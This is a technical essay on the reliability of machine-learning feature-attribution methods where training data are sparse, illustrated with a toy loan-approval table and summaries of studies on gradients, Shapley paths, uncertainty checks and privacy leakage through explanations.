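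The result depends on the baseline. H's income receives 0.92 if we start from an income of zero, but only 0.28 if we start from the average applicant, who earns 3.43 and would already get the loan. The two figures measure different things, and the user has to decide which comparison makes sense.

The path matters too, as soon as features interact. For the second lender, three paths from B to H give the following results.

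| Path from B to H | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Income rises first, then years | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Years rise first, then income | 0.58 | 0.01 |

Each row adds up to 0.59, so we can't use completeness to decide which is right. The second path goes through an applicant who earns 9 after one year in the job, whom this lender would refuse. The third goes through one who earns 2 after six years. Averaging these two rows gives the Shapley values relative to B, (0.17, 0.42). The straight line avoids both extremes, but its midpoint is 2.9 away from the nearest record. The results of a path method therefore depend on the model's outputs for people who are not in the table, much as the results of queries do.

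Researchers have proposed many other paths. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) derives its path from the model's own gradients, and contrasts this with an earlier method that uses a generative model to keep the path near the data. *FRInGe* (2026) defines its path in terms of the model's predicted probabilities. Of these three methods, only the one with a generative model aims to stay near the data, and it can do so only as well as that model has learned where the data lie.

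### Influence of internal units

Internal access also makes it possible to explain a prediction by the intermediate quantities that the model computes. Leino, Sen and colleagues, in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, split a network into a first part $h$, which turns the input into the activations $z$ of a chosen layer, and a second part $g$, which turns those activations into the output. The influence of unit $j$ is

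$$\chi_j=\int\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(x)}P(x)\,dx,$$

where $P$ is a distribution of inputs that the user chooses. If $P$ contains a single input, this is the ordinary gradient with respect to the unit.

In the second lender's model, the product $s(\text{income}-5)\,s(3-\text{years})$ is such a unit. It is close to 1 for people with high salaries in new jobs and only 0.05 at H. But its influence on H's probability of approval is −1.00, so the model would refuse the loan if the unit became active. An investigator who looked only at the activation might dismiss the unit as irrelevant.

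Leino and colleagues found something similar in VGG16, a network that classifies photographs. They kept only the units of one layer that were most influential for a given class, then measured what share of that class's pictures the reduced network recognised. For chainsaws, the share rose from 14% with the full network to 71%. When they chose units by average activation instead, it was 21%. They tried many numbers of units and kept the best result for each method, so the difference between the methods is more informative than the improvement over the full network.

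The result still depends on the data through the choice of $P$. Averaged over all seven applicants, the influence of the second lender's unit is −0.57 instead of −1.00. The unit detects people with high salaries in new jobs, so we might prefer to average over them, but the table has none and we would have to invent them.

Leino and colleagues require that influence depend only on the model's gradients at inputs that $P$ can produce, because a network's behaviour elsewhere is "unpredictable". They point out that integrated gradients may not meet this condition. Their requirement is weaker than the one for time series. It allows different explanations for two models that give the same output on every input $P$ can produce but have different gradients at those inputs, as in the example with the fixed multiple.

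### Models that revert to a default

The logistic model behaves sensibly at H because its formula continues the same trend at every income. Other kinds of model return to a default value where they have no data, so their exact gradients there reflect how the prediction approaches that default.

Baehrens and colleagues discuss this for Gaussian process classification, which computes a score $\bar f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x,x_i)$ from the training points and also a variance $v(x)$, which grows with distance from them. The probability of the positive class is

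$$p(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar f(x)}{\sqrt{1+v(x)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Far from all training points, every kernel value is close to zero, so $\bar f$ approaches 0 and $p$ approaches 0.5. If the points at the edge of the data are negative, $p$ starts below 0.5 and rises towards it as we move outwards. The gradient of $p$ therefore points away from all the training data, including the positive points. The growing variance pushes in the same direction, because it shrinks the negative score further.

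In the loan table, the applicants with the lowest incomes were all refused. For someone who earns 0.5 after one year in the job, a Gaussian process with a kernel of width 1 would predict a higher probability of approval if their income fell further.

On H's side of the table, the direction reverses. If we also set the prior variance to 1, the process gives H a probability of 0.67 and a gradient of practically zero, because H is at the peak of the bump it creates. For an applicant with the same income and eight years in the job, the probability is 0.52 and the gradient is (0, −0.043). Longer service now seems to count against the applicant, and income seems irrelevant. The gradient points back towards H, the only record close enough to have much influence, so the ranking of the features reflects how the applicant differs from H.

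Baehrens and colleagues reply that such vectors are very short and do not prevent users from finding the most influential features. With ten years in the job, the entry would already be down to −0.0002. Their reply is reasonable for a map of many vectors, where the longest ones stand out. But an applicant who receives a single explanation has no other vector to compare it with, and a chart of each feature's share of the total would show 100% for years in job.

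Support vector machines have the same problem. Their score is $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x_i,x)+b$, which tends to the constant $b$ outside the clusters. (Baehrens and colleagues write that it tends to zero, but their formula gives $b$.) Just beyond a positive cluster, the score falls back towards $b$, so moving further from the negative class appears to make a positive label less likely. If $b$ is negative, everyone far enough from the records gets a refusal, however much they earn.

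Each of these gradients is correct for its model. If a lender used the Gaussian process, two more years in the job would lower the applicant's probability of approval, but nothing in the seven records supports that effect. The logistic model, the Gaussian process and the support vector machine can all fit the same decisions and still disagree about applicants beyond H, so the gradient there depends mostly on the type of model the lender chose.

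### Directions in which the data never vary

The training data can also leave a model poorly constrained in some directions, even at a point with many neighbours. Images and other data with many features often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. We can split a gradient at a point near this surface into a part along the surface, which describes changes that occur in real data, and a part that leads off it, which the training labels do little to constrain.

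*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) proposed that gradient explanations make more sense to people the more closely they follow the surface the data lie on. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proved that a model's gradients follow this surface if and only if the model is robust to changes that lead off it. Whether an exact gradient makes sense to people therefore depends partly on how the model behaves where there are no data. Someone can also deliberately alter an explanation by changing the model in those regions, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes.

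### A toxic substructure that the model missed

Baehrens and colleagues' study of mutations shows how scarce data can mislead a user even when the gradient is exact. They described 6,512 compounds by how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurs in them. They trained a Gaussian process on 2,000 of them to predict whether a compound causes mutations, then calculated the gradient for each of the other 4,512.

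The researchers ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Nine of the ten known toxic ones came near the top, with an average rank of 19, and five substructures known to reduce toxicity came close to the bottom, with an average rank of 138. But the tenth toxic substructure, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked only 81st. Very few compounds contain it, and too few of those were in the training set for the model to learn its effect.

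The low rank correctly describes the model, which hardly responds to aromatic nitrosamine. But the ranking would mislead a chemist looking for dangerous substructures, and access to the model's internals could not prevent this. A value near zero is therefore as ambiguous here as it was for counterfactual influence.

This ambiguity also affects one of the study's findings about steroids. Epoxides, which make many compounds mutagenic, had almost no influence in steroids, and chemists already knew that they don't make steroids mutagenic. Another toxic substructure, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed to have less influence in steroids, which the researchers had not seen reported before. This could be a discovery, or the training set could have contained too few steroids with that substructure.

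### Direct comparisons

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared three methods that read a network's internals with three that only query it. Two of the four neural networks they used detect malicious Android apps, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds vulnerabilities in source code. To measure accuracy, they removed the top-ranked features, much as Bley and colleagues did, so a lower remaining score is better. They measured stability by explaining the same input several times and calculating the overlap between the top features.

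| Method | Access | Accuracy (lower is better) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | internal | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | internal | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | query | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Plain gradients | internal | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | query | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | query | 0.823 | 0.279 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. LEMNA resembles LIME but combines several linear models.

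Access to the model's internals did not guarantee a good explanation. Plain gradients beat LIME on three of the four systems but did worse on average, because they lost heavily on the one that finds vulnerabilities (0.856 against 0.571). The test may also favour integrated gradients, because it removes features by setting them to zero or an equivalent, and researchers often use a baseline of zeros for that method. The internal methods are perfectly stable only because they involve no random sampling, so if an explanation were misleading, they would still give the same one every time.

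The internal methods had their clearest advantage in flat regions. LIME and SHAP need some of their altered inputs to receive a different label, and Warnecke and colleagues found that about 5% could be enough. For one of the Android systems, only 31% of the harmless apps reached this level. Random changes hardly ever made a harmless app look malicious, so the query methods often had no change in the output to explain, as happened with LIME at H. The internal methods still returned an answer for every app, though not necessarily a correct one.

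The researchers also tried to imitate internal access by training new networks on the original network's predictions and explaining the new networks instead. About 70% of the top ten features matched the original's for one Android system, and about 55% matched for the PDF system. Networks that make similar predictions can therefore have noticeably different explanations.

This study averaged over ordinary test data and did not examine isolated inputs. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, tested explanations on inputs from new settings. Their "data-driven" explanations come from methods such as gradients applied to a trained model, not from the data alone. One test used about 11,000 wildlife-camera photographs of animals from four locations and kept each location out of training in turn. They explained the predictions with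 Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network to highlight parts of a picture. Its fidelity score fell from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at new ones, and it sometimes highlighted tree branches instead of the animal. On tabular data about urban land, the scientific consistency score for plain gradients fell from 0.535 to −0.113.

Part of this decline probably comes from the models. The animal classifier was right only 46.1% of the time at new locations, and a gradient that highlights branches may accurately explain a network that has learned to rely on branches. Li and colleagues raised accuracy to 53.0% by training the network to give consistent explanations across locations, which changes the model instead of the explanation method. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also reports that methods that explain a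 prediction by selecting a subset of the input perform poorly on unfamiliar images.

Some methods that have full access to a network's internals still depend on having learned from enough examples similar to the input. Dictionary-based methods, for instance, describe a network's activations as combinations of directions learned from examples. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that these descriptions become less faithful as inputs move away from the original distribution, both in a small test network and in the language models GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B.

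### Paths through real people

Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, directly measured what happens when a path leaves the data. Their network predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants, each of which takes the value 0, 1 or 2. The network turns each value into a vector but has no vector for 0.5, for example, so they ran integrated gradients between the vectors. They compared a straight path from a healthy person to a patient with a path that passes through other people in the study.

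Gradients averaged 2.81 on the straight path and 1.12 on the path through real people, and their variance from one step to the next was almost ten times as high on the straight path. The two paths' rankings of the variants had a correlation of only 0.41. When the researchers reset each patient's top-ranked variants, the path through real people scored 0.39 and the straight path 0.48, where lower is better. But a version of SHAP that drew its replacements from real people also scored 0.39, using only queries to the model. In this test, staying close to real people seems to have mattered more than having access to the model's internals.

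It is unclear how often the new path passes through other people. The method allows an intermediate person only if that person matches both endpoints at every variant where the endpoints match each other. The endpoints differ at 612 variants on average, which leaves more than 1,000 that the intermediate person must match. Even a patient's nearest neighbour differs from the patient at 198 variants, so suitable people should be rare. When there are none, the method returns to the straight line, so the reported average of 4.1 steps per path is surprising.

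Niwarthana and colleagues also simulated people from real genetic sequences and made 30 variants responsible for a disease, so they knew which variants each method should find. They scored the methods on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.018.

| Effects of the variants | People in training | Path through real people | Straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting | 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
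| Interacting | 200 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Additive | 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The choice of path made almost no difference when the variants' effects were additive, just as all paths from B to H give the same result for the first lender. When the effects interacted, the better path helped with both 2,000 and 200 people in the training data, but its score was two thirds lower with 200. The real study had only 217 participants, and the researchers warn that rankings from so few people are weak evidence about individual variants.

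At H, a path through real applicants would need the same long jump as FACE did, across the region where the two lenders disagree.

The table compares the three kinds of method.

| Method | What it needs | What it explains | In sparse regions | In flat regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | recorded inputs and the classifier's labels | the pattern in the recorded decisions | unreliable or zero; cannot separate models that agree on the records | Parzen vector close to zero; MIM can point towards the bulk of the data |
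| Query | the ability to submit new inputs | the model's response to the chosen inputs | can separate such models, but the decisive inputs may be unrealistic | no influence unless the queries reach a threshold |
| Internal | parameters, gradients or activations | the model's own function, at one input, along a path or at an internal unit | exact for the model, whose behaviour there may have no support in the data | plain gradient close to zero; a path can cross the threshold if the baseline is on the other side |

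## How can a user tell that an explanation rests on too few data?

The explanations for B and H each consist of two numbers, which don't show how many records they are based on. Someone who has only the table can find out by running a few checks, starting with the one that takes the least work. The checks should leave out the applicant's own record, because otherwise H would count as its own perfect neighbour.

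### Are there any neighbours?

The kernel sum adds the weights of the other records without dividing by their total. A record at the same point counts as 1, a record one bandwidth away as 0.61, and a record two bandwidths away as 0.14. With σ = 1, the sum is about 2.3 at B and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at H. The nearest record is at a distance of 1 from B and 7.07 from H. These figures are enough to show that no nearby records support H's explanation.

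Low density is also a sign that the model itself may be unreliable. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) measures how much the models in an ensemble disagree about the same input. On the Adult data, census records used to predict high incomes, disagreement rose sharply as density fell.

A kernel sum can look reasonable even when the neighbours are distant and unrepresentative. Seventeen applicants who were each two bandwidths from B would also give a sum of 2.3, even if they were all on the same side of B or all had the same label. Summing the kernel values separately for each label at least reveals a missing label. At B, the sums are 1.1 for approved applicants and 1.2 for refused ones, so both labels are present.

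### How many records share the estimate?

If $w_i$ is record $i$'s share of the total weight, the effective number of points is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective number is 5 when five records have equal shares and close to 1 when a single record dominates. With σ = 1, the effective number at B is 4.9 if we count B's own record and 4.3 if we don't. At H it is 1.0 with H's own record, which has nearly all the weight, and 1.7 without it, when D and F share the estimate.

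This number can mislead because it depends only on how evenly the records share the weight, and distant records can share it very evenly. The table leaves out the applicant's own record.

| σ | Kernel sum at B | Effective number at B | Kernel sum at H | Effective number at H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.004 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.85 | 5.3 |

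At σ = 4, H has a higher effective number than B, although H's nearest neighbour is still 7.07 away. The effective number is even more misleading when there are many features, because most records are then about equally far from any point. In the rough calculation for the tilted face, the other pictures had a combined weight of only 0.03, but their effective number would still be above 12,000 if they were all equally distant.

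The Parzen vector needs enough records of each label, but the total can be high even when one label has too few. At H with σ = 1, E has almost all the refused applicants' weight, so the effective number of refused applicants is 1.0.

### Does the sign survive resampling?

The bootstrap draws a new table at random from the existing records, allowing repeats, and recalculates the explanation. After many repetitions, the user can see how often each feature's influence changes sign. With six records besides the applicant's own, we can calculate these frequencies exactly.

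For B, a higher income raises the estimated probability of approval in 91% of resampled tables. The other 9% each contain only one label, so every influence is zero. The influence of years in job is positive in more than a fifth of the tables and negative in more than a third, so its sign is unreliable.

At H, years in job fail the check the same way. But income's sign is positive in 97% of the tables, which would make H's explanation look more reliable than B's. Every approved applicant in the cluster earns more than every refused one, so resampling them can't reverse the sign, however far away H is. The bootstrap measures how much the result depends on which of the recorded applicants are in the table, but it can't add a high earner with a new job, the kind of applicant who would reveal the second lender's condition.

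### Does the ranking hold when the window changes?

Income ranks first for B at every bandwidth from 0.5 to 10. It also ranks first for H at every bandwidth from 1 to 10 when H's own record is left out. For H, this agreement across bandwidths is weak evidence, because all these windows use the same six distant applicants. Any window wide enough to give D substantial weight at H also covers the rest of the cluster.

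MIM has no bandwidth unless its weight function includes one, but we can change the weight from $1/d^2$ to $1/d$. B's vector then changes from (−3.09, 0.43) to (−4.52, −0.29). Income keeps its sign and rank, but the years-in-job component changes sign. H's vector changes from (−0.02, −0.07) to (0.22, −0.29). Income now appears to favour H's approval instead of counting against it, so neither of H's vectors is safe to report.

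### How much influence would noise receive?

Shuffling the other applicants' labels breaks any connection between features and decisions. Any influence that remains is what the method produces from noise, including any bias of the kind the non-bias axiom forbids. If a feature's influence is as large in many shuffled tables as in the real one, the real figure is not evidence that the feature matters.

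There are 15 ways to distribute four approvals and two refusals among B's six fellow applicants. With σ = 1 and B's record left out, income has an influence of 0.405 in the real table, the largest of the 15. Years in job have an influence of −0.042, and 12 of the 15 arrangements, including the real one, produce a value at least as far from zero. Even the income result is modest evidence, since the real table would rank first by chance one time in 15.

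H's six fellow applicants have three approvals and three refusals, which can be arranged among them in 20 ways. Every arrangement gives both features at least as much influence as the real table does. In 12 of them, income's influence is about 0.2 in size, compared with 0.0007 in the real table. From this check, the user can correctly conclude that H's vector is indistinguishable from noise.

The test would give a similar warning in a flat region full of approvals, so the user needs the kernel sum to tell such a region from one with sparse data. It also can't detect a proxy. A feature that the lender ignores but that correlates with income would pass, because its association with the decisions is real. With many features, some will pass by chance. If 30 irrelevant features each have a 5% chance of passing, we should expect one or two false findings.

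For counterfactual influence, a simpler safeguard is to print the number of matching pairs beside every score. The score of zero for years in job rests on only two pairs, so at the 95% confidence level, the feature could still reverse the decision in up to 78% of such pairs. Thirty independent pairs with no reversals would lower that limit to about 10%.

### Do neighbours get similar counterfactual explanations?

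Counterfactual explanations need a different check because they suggest a changed input instead of scoring features. In *BoXoR-C*, Maratea and Lugubre group similar inputs and examine whether the same features change the classifier's decision throughout a group. They build on the Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio, which Alfeo and colleagues introduced in 2023.

1. Keep only the inputs that are relatively close to an input of the other class.
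2. For each one, search between it and its nearest neighbours of the other class for the smallest change that reverses the decision.
3. Put one changed feature at a time back to its original value. The feature is relevant if this restores the original decision.
4. Count how often each feature is relevant.

For each cluster separately, BoXoR-C reports the share of inputs for which a feature is relevant, the variance of that share, and the entropy, which is high when the relevant features differ a lot from one input to the next. Maratea and Lugubre treat a feature as random within a cluster if the variance exceeds 0.17, meaning it is relevant for between 22% and 78% of the inputs. This label may be too harsh, because a feature that matters for exactly half a cluster could indicate two distinct subgroups.

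They tested the method on three public data sets, in both directions:

- On 48,842 census records with logistic regression, education was relevant for over 80% of the largest cluster of high earners. Two of the five clusters had no consistent pattern. For low earners, capital gains dominated three of six clusters, and explanations in the other three varied widely.
- On 768 diabetes records with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, most clusters were unstable. Among people without diabetes, only one cluster had a clearly dominant feature, glucose.
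- On 32,581 loan records, also with XGBoost, income was the most consistent factor in moving a borrower from low to high risk.

A stable cluster can contain few explanations. In the loan data, a cluster of only five had low entropy because length of employment dominated it, and Maratea and Lugubre caution that such explanations may not generalise. Their method also discards inputs far from the other class. They kept the closest 20% in the two larger data sets and 80% in the diabetes data, and either cut-off would exclude H. The search requires query access as well, because it tests new inputs.

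### Uncertainty estimates for other attributions

*φ-Table* (2025) lists several sources of uncertainty in attributions that use the model, including random alterations of the input, the choice of background sample and the fitted model. An interval that covers one source may leave out the others.

*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026), for example, fits a Bayesian approximation to a model's predictions and gives each feature a 90% credible interval. Its method, EAGLE, produced narrower intervals than two Bayesian versions of LIME on German credit records and the Adult data. These intervals describe uncertainty about the approximation's coefficients, so more queries around H could make them very narrow without adding any real applicants to the region.

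Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, come closer to measuring a shortage of data. They ask how much a Shapley value could change if a few extra records with unknown labels had reached the tree's leaves, the end points that hold its predictions. If $n$ of a leaf's $N$ training records are positive, adding $m$ unknown ones puts its predicted probability between

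$$\frac{n}{N+m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n+m}{N+m}.$$

Adding two records to a leaf with 30 positives out of 50 could move its value from 0.60 to as low as 0.58 or as high as 0.62, while adding them to a leaf whose only record is positive could lower its value from 1 to 0.33. Shapley values are weighted sums of the leaf values, so the method can find the placement of the extra records that changes a feature's Shapley value most.

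In one example, a tree predicted that a patient did not have diabetes. Glucose had an influence of 0.137, with an interval from 0.133 to 0.141, and body mass index had 0.130, with an interval from 0.122 to 0.135. These intervals overlap, so the order of the two features is uncertain, but both are well above the interval for age, from 0.053 to 0.073. The user can therefore trust that glucose and body mass index are the two most influential features, at least under this kind of change.

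The method keeps the tree's structure fixed, which limits what it can detect. A tree that splits the loan table at an income of 2.5 puts H in the same leaf as C, D and F. With two extra records, income's Shapley value for H's approval lies between 0.24 and 0.43, the same as for C. Years in job gets an interval from 0 to 0 because the tree never uses it. The leaf contains enough records to look fairly safe, but the interval does not reflect how far H is from the others.

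The model's uncertainty about an input can also be a warning sign. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added small amounts of random noise to inputs and found that SHAP rankings changed more for inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge. A predicted probability close to 0 or 1 is a poorer guide. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that even for confident predictions, rankings could differ between runs about as much as random rankings.

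### When should the explanation be withheld?

The number of records needed depends on the size of the influence, so the variance theory gives no universal minimum. As a rough test, we can require an influence $g$ to be at least twice its standard deviation. By the earlier approximation, the number of records within two bandwidths must then exceed $2\tau^2/(\sigma^2g^2)$, where $\tau^2$ is the spread of the labels. At B, where $\tau^2$ is about 0.25 with B's own record left out, an influence of 0.405 needs about three records, while an influence of 0.05 needs about 200. The same table can therefore have enough records to support a statement about income but too few to support one about years in job.

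The required number also depends on the bandwidth and the mix of labels, and no number of records in the cluster would rule out a special condition for high earners. An organisation could set its own minimum by taking applicants in a dense area, deleting their neighbours a few at a time, and noting when the explanations change. That minimum would apply only to similar data and the same method.

B's explanation should name income and state that the effect of years in job is unclear. For H, it would be better to withhold the scores and state that the nearest recorded applicant is 7.07 away. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that explaining a highly uncertain prediction may give users false confidence. A chart of H's two influences would carry the same risk, even with a footnote about the lack of near neighbours.

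### People unlike most of the records

Withholding weak explanations protects people from bad advice, but it mostly leaves people who differ from everyone else without an explanation. Suppose two groups make up 1% and 99% of the records, don't overlap, and are equally spread out. With the same bandwidth, the smaller group has 1/99 of the density, so its influence estimates have about ten times the standard deviation. This would barely affect an average quality score for the whole table, which is a good reason to report effective numbers and distances for each group separately.

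An applicant can be unusual without belonging to a disadvantaged group. H, for example, is isolated because of a high income and long service. Conversely, members of a small minority may have plenty of neighbours if they closely resemble other applicants.

Explanations can also put unusual people's privacy at risk. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether someone's record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on hospital patients, being in the data could itself be sensitive. The paper tested gradients, integrated gradients and other methods that pass the output back through a network, as well as LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. It also tested explanations that return the training records with the most influence on a prediction.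 It did not test Parzen vectors or MIM.

Gradients revealed membership, meaning whether a record was in the training data, on shopping data with 600 features and hospital-stay data with 6,170. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from training records, so their gradients are often smaller. Attacks using gradients did no better than guessing on two data sets with far fewer features, and attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad never beat guessing. Shokri and colleagues suggest that LIME and SmoothGrad leak less because they use unrealistic inputs, which may also make them less faithful to the model. In artificial data with a fixed number of records, gradient size was almost unrelated to membership below about 100 features. A relationship appeared between about 1,000 and 10,000 features, where the data are much sparser, and then weakened again. *SoK* (2026) also stresses that leakage depends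 on the number of features, the number of classes and overfitting, so a method has no fixed level of risk.

The study's main findings about minorities concern only explanations that return training records. The table shows how often a person's own record was among the five returned to explain their prediction.

| Data set | Group | Share of the data | Own record returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic patients | everyone | 100% | 63% |
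| Diabetic patients | children under 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Diabetic patients | Asian American | 0.6% | 70% |
| Census | everyone | 100% | 21% |
| Census | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 40% |
| Census | Black | 10% | 16% |
| Census | aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 1% |

Each training set had 2,000 records, so the figure for children is based on only about four patients per set. The last two rows show that a small group is not always more exposed. Almost all the young people in the census data had low incomes, so the model could predict their label from their age without relying on any one record. Records that don't fit such a pattern are more likely to strongly influence their own predictions.

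The evidence is weaker for gradients. An earlier version of the study, *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick), found that the most accurate attacks were on small classes, but the correlation between class size and accuracy was only −0.23. Accuracy also varies more by chance in small classes, which would produce some very high values anyway. Attacks on outliers became less accurate with distance from the training data. The outliers' gradients were generally small, so the attacker classified most outliers as training records, including records of people whose data the model had never used.

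Data-only explanations could leak information too, although this study provides no direct evidence. At σ = 4, the influence of years in job on H's approval is 0.024 if H's record is in the table and −0.001 if it isn't. Someone who knew the other records could therefore tell from the explanation whether the table included H's. Adding a thousand applicants near B would make B's record almost impossible to detect this way but would do little to hide H's. Leaving the applicant's own record out of the calculation would remove this clue, but H's explanation would still depend heavily on a few other people's records.
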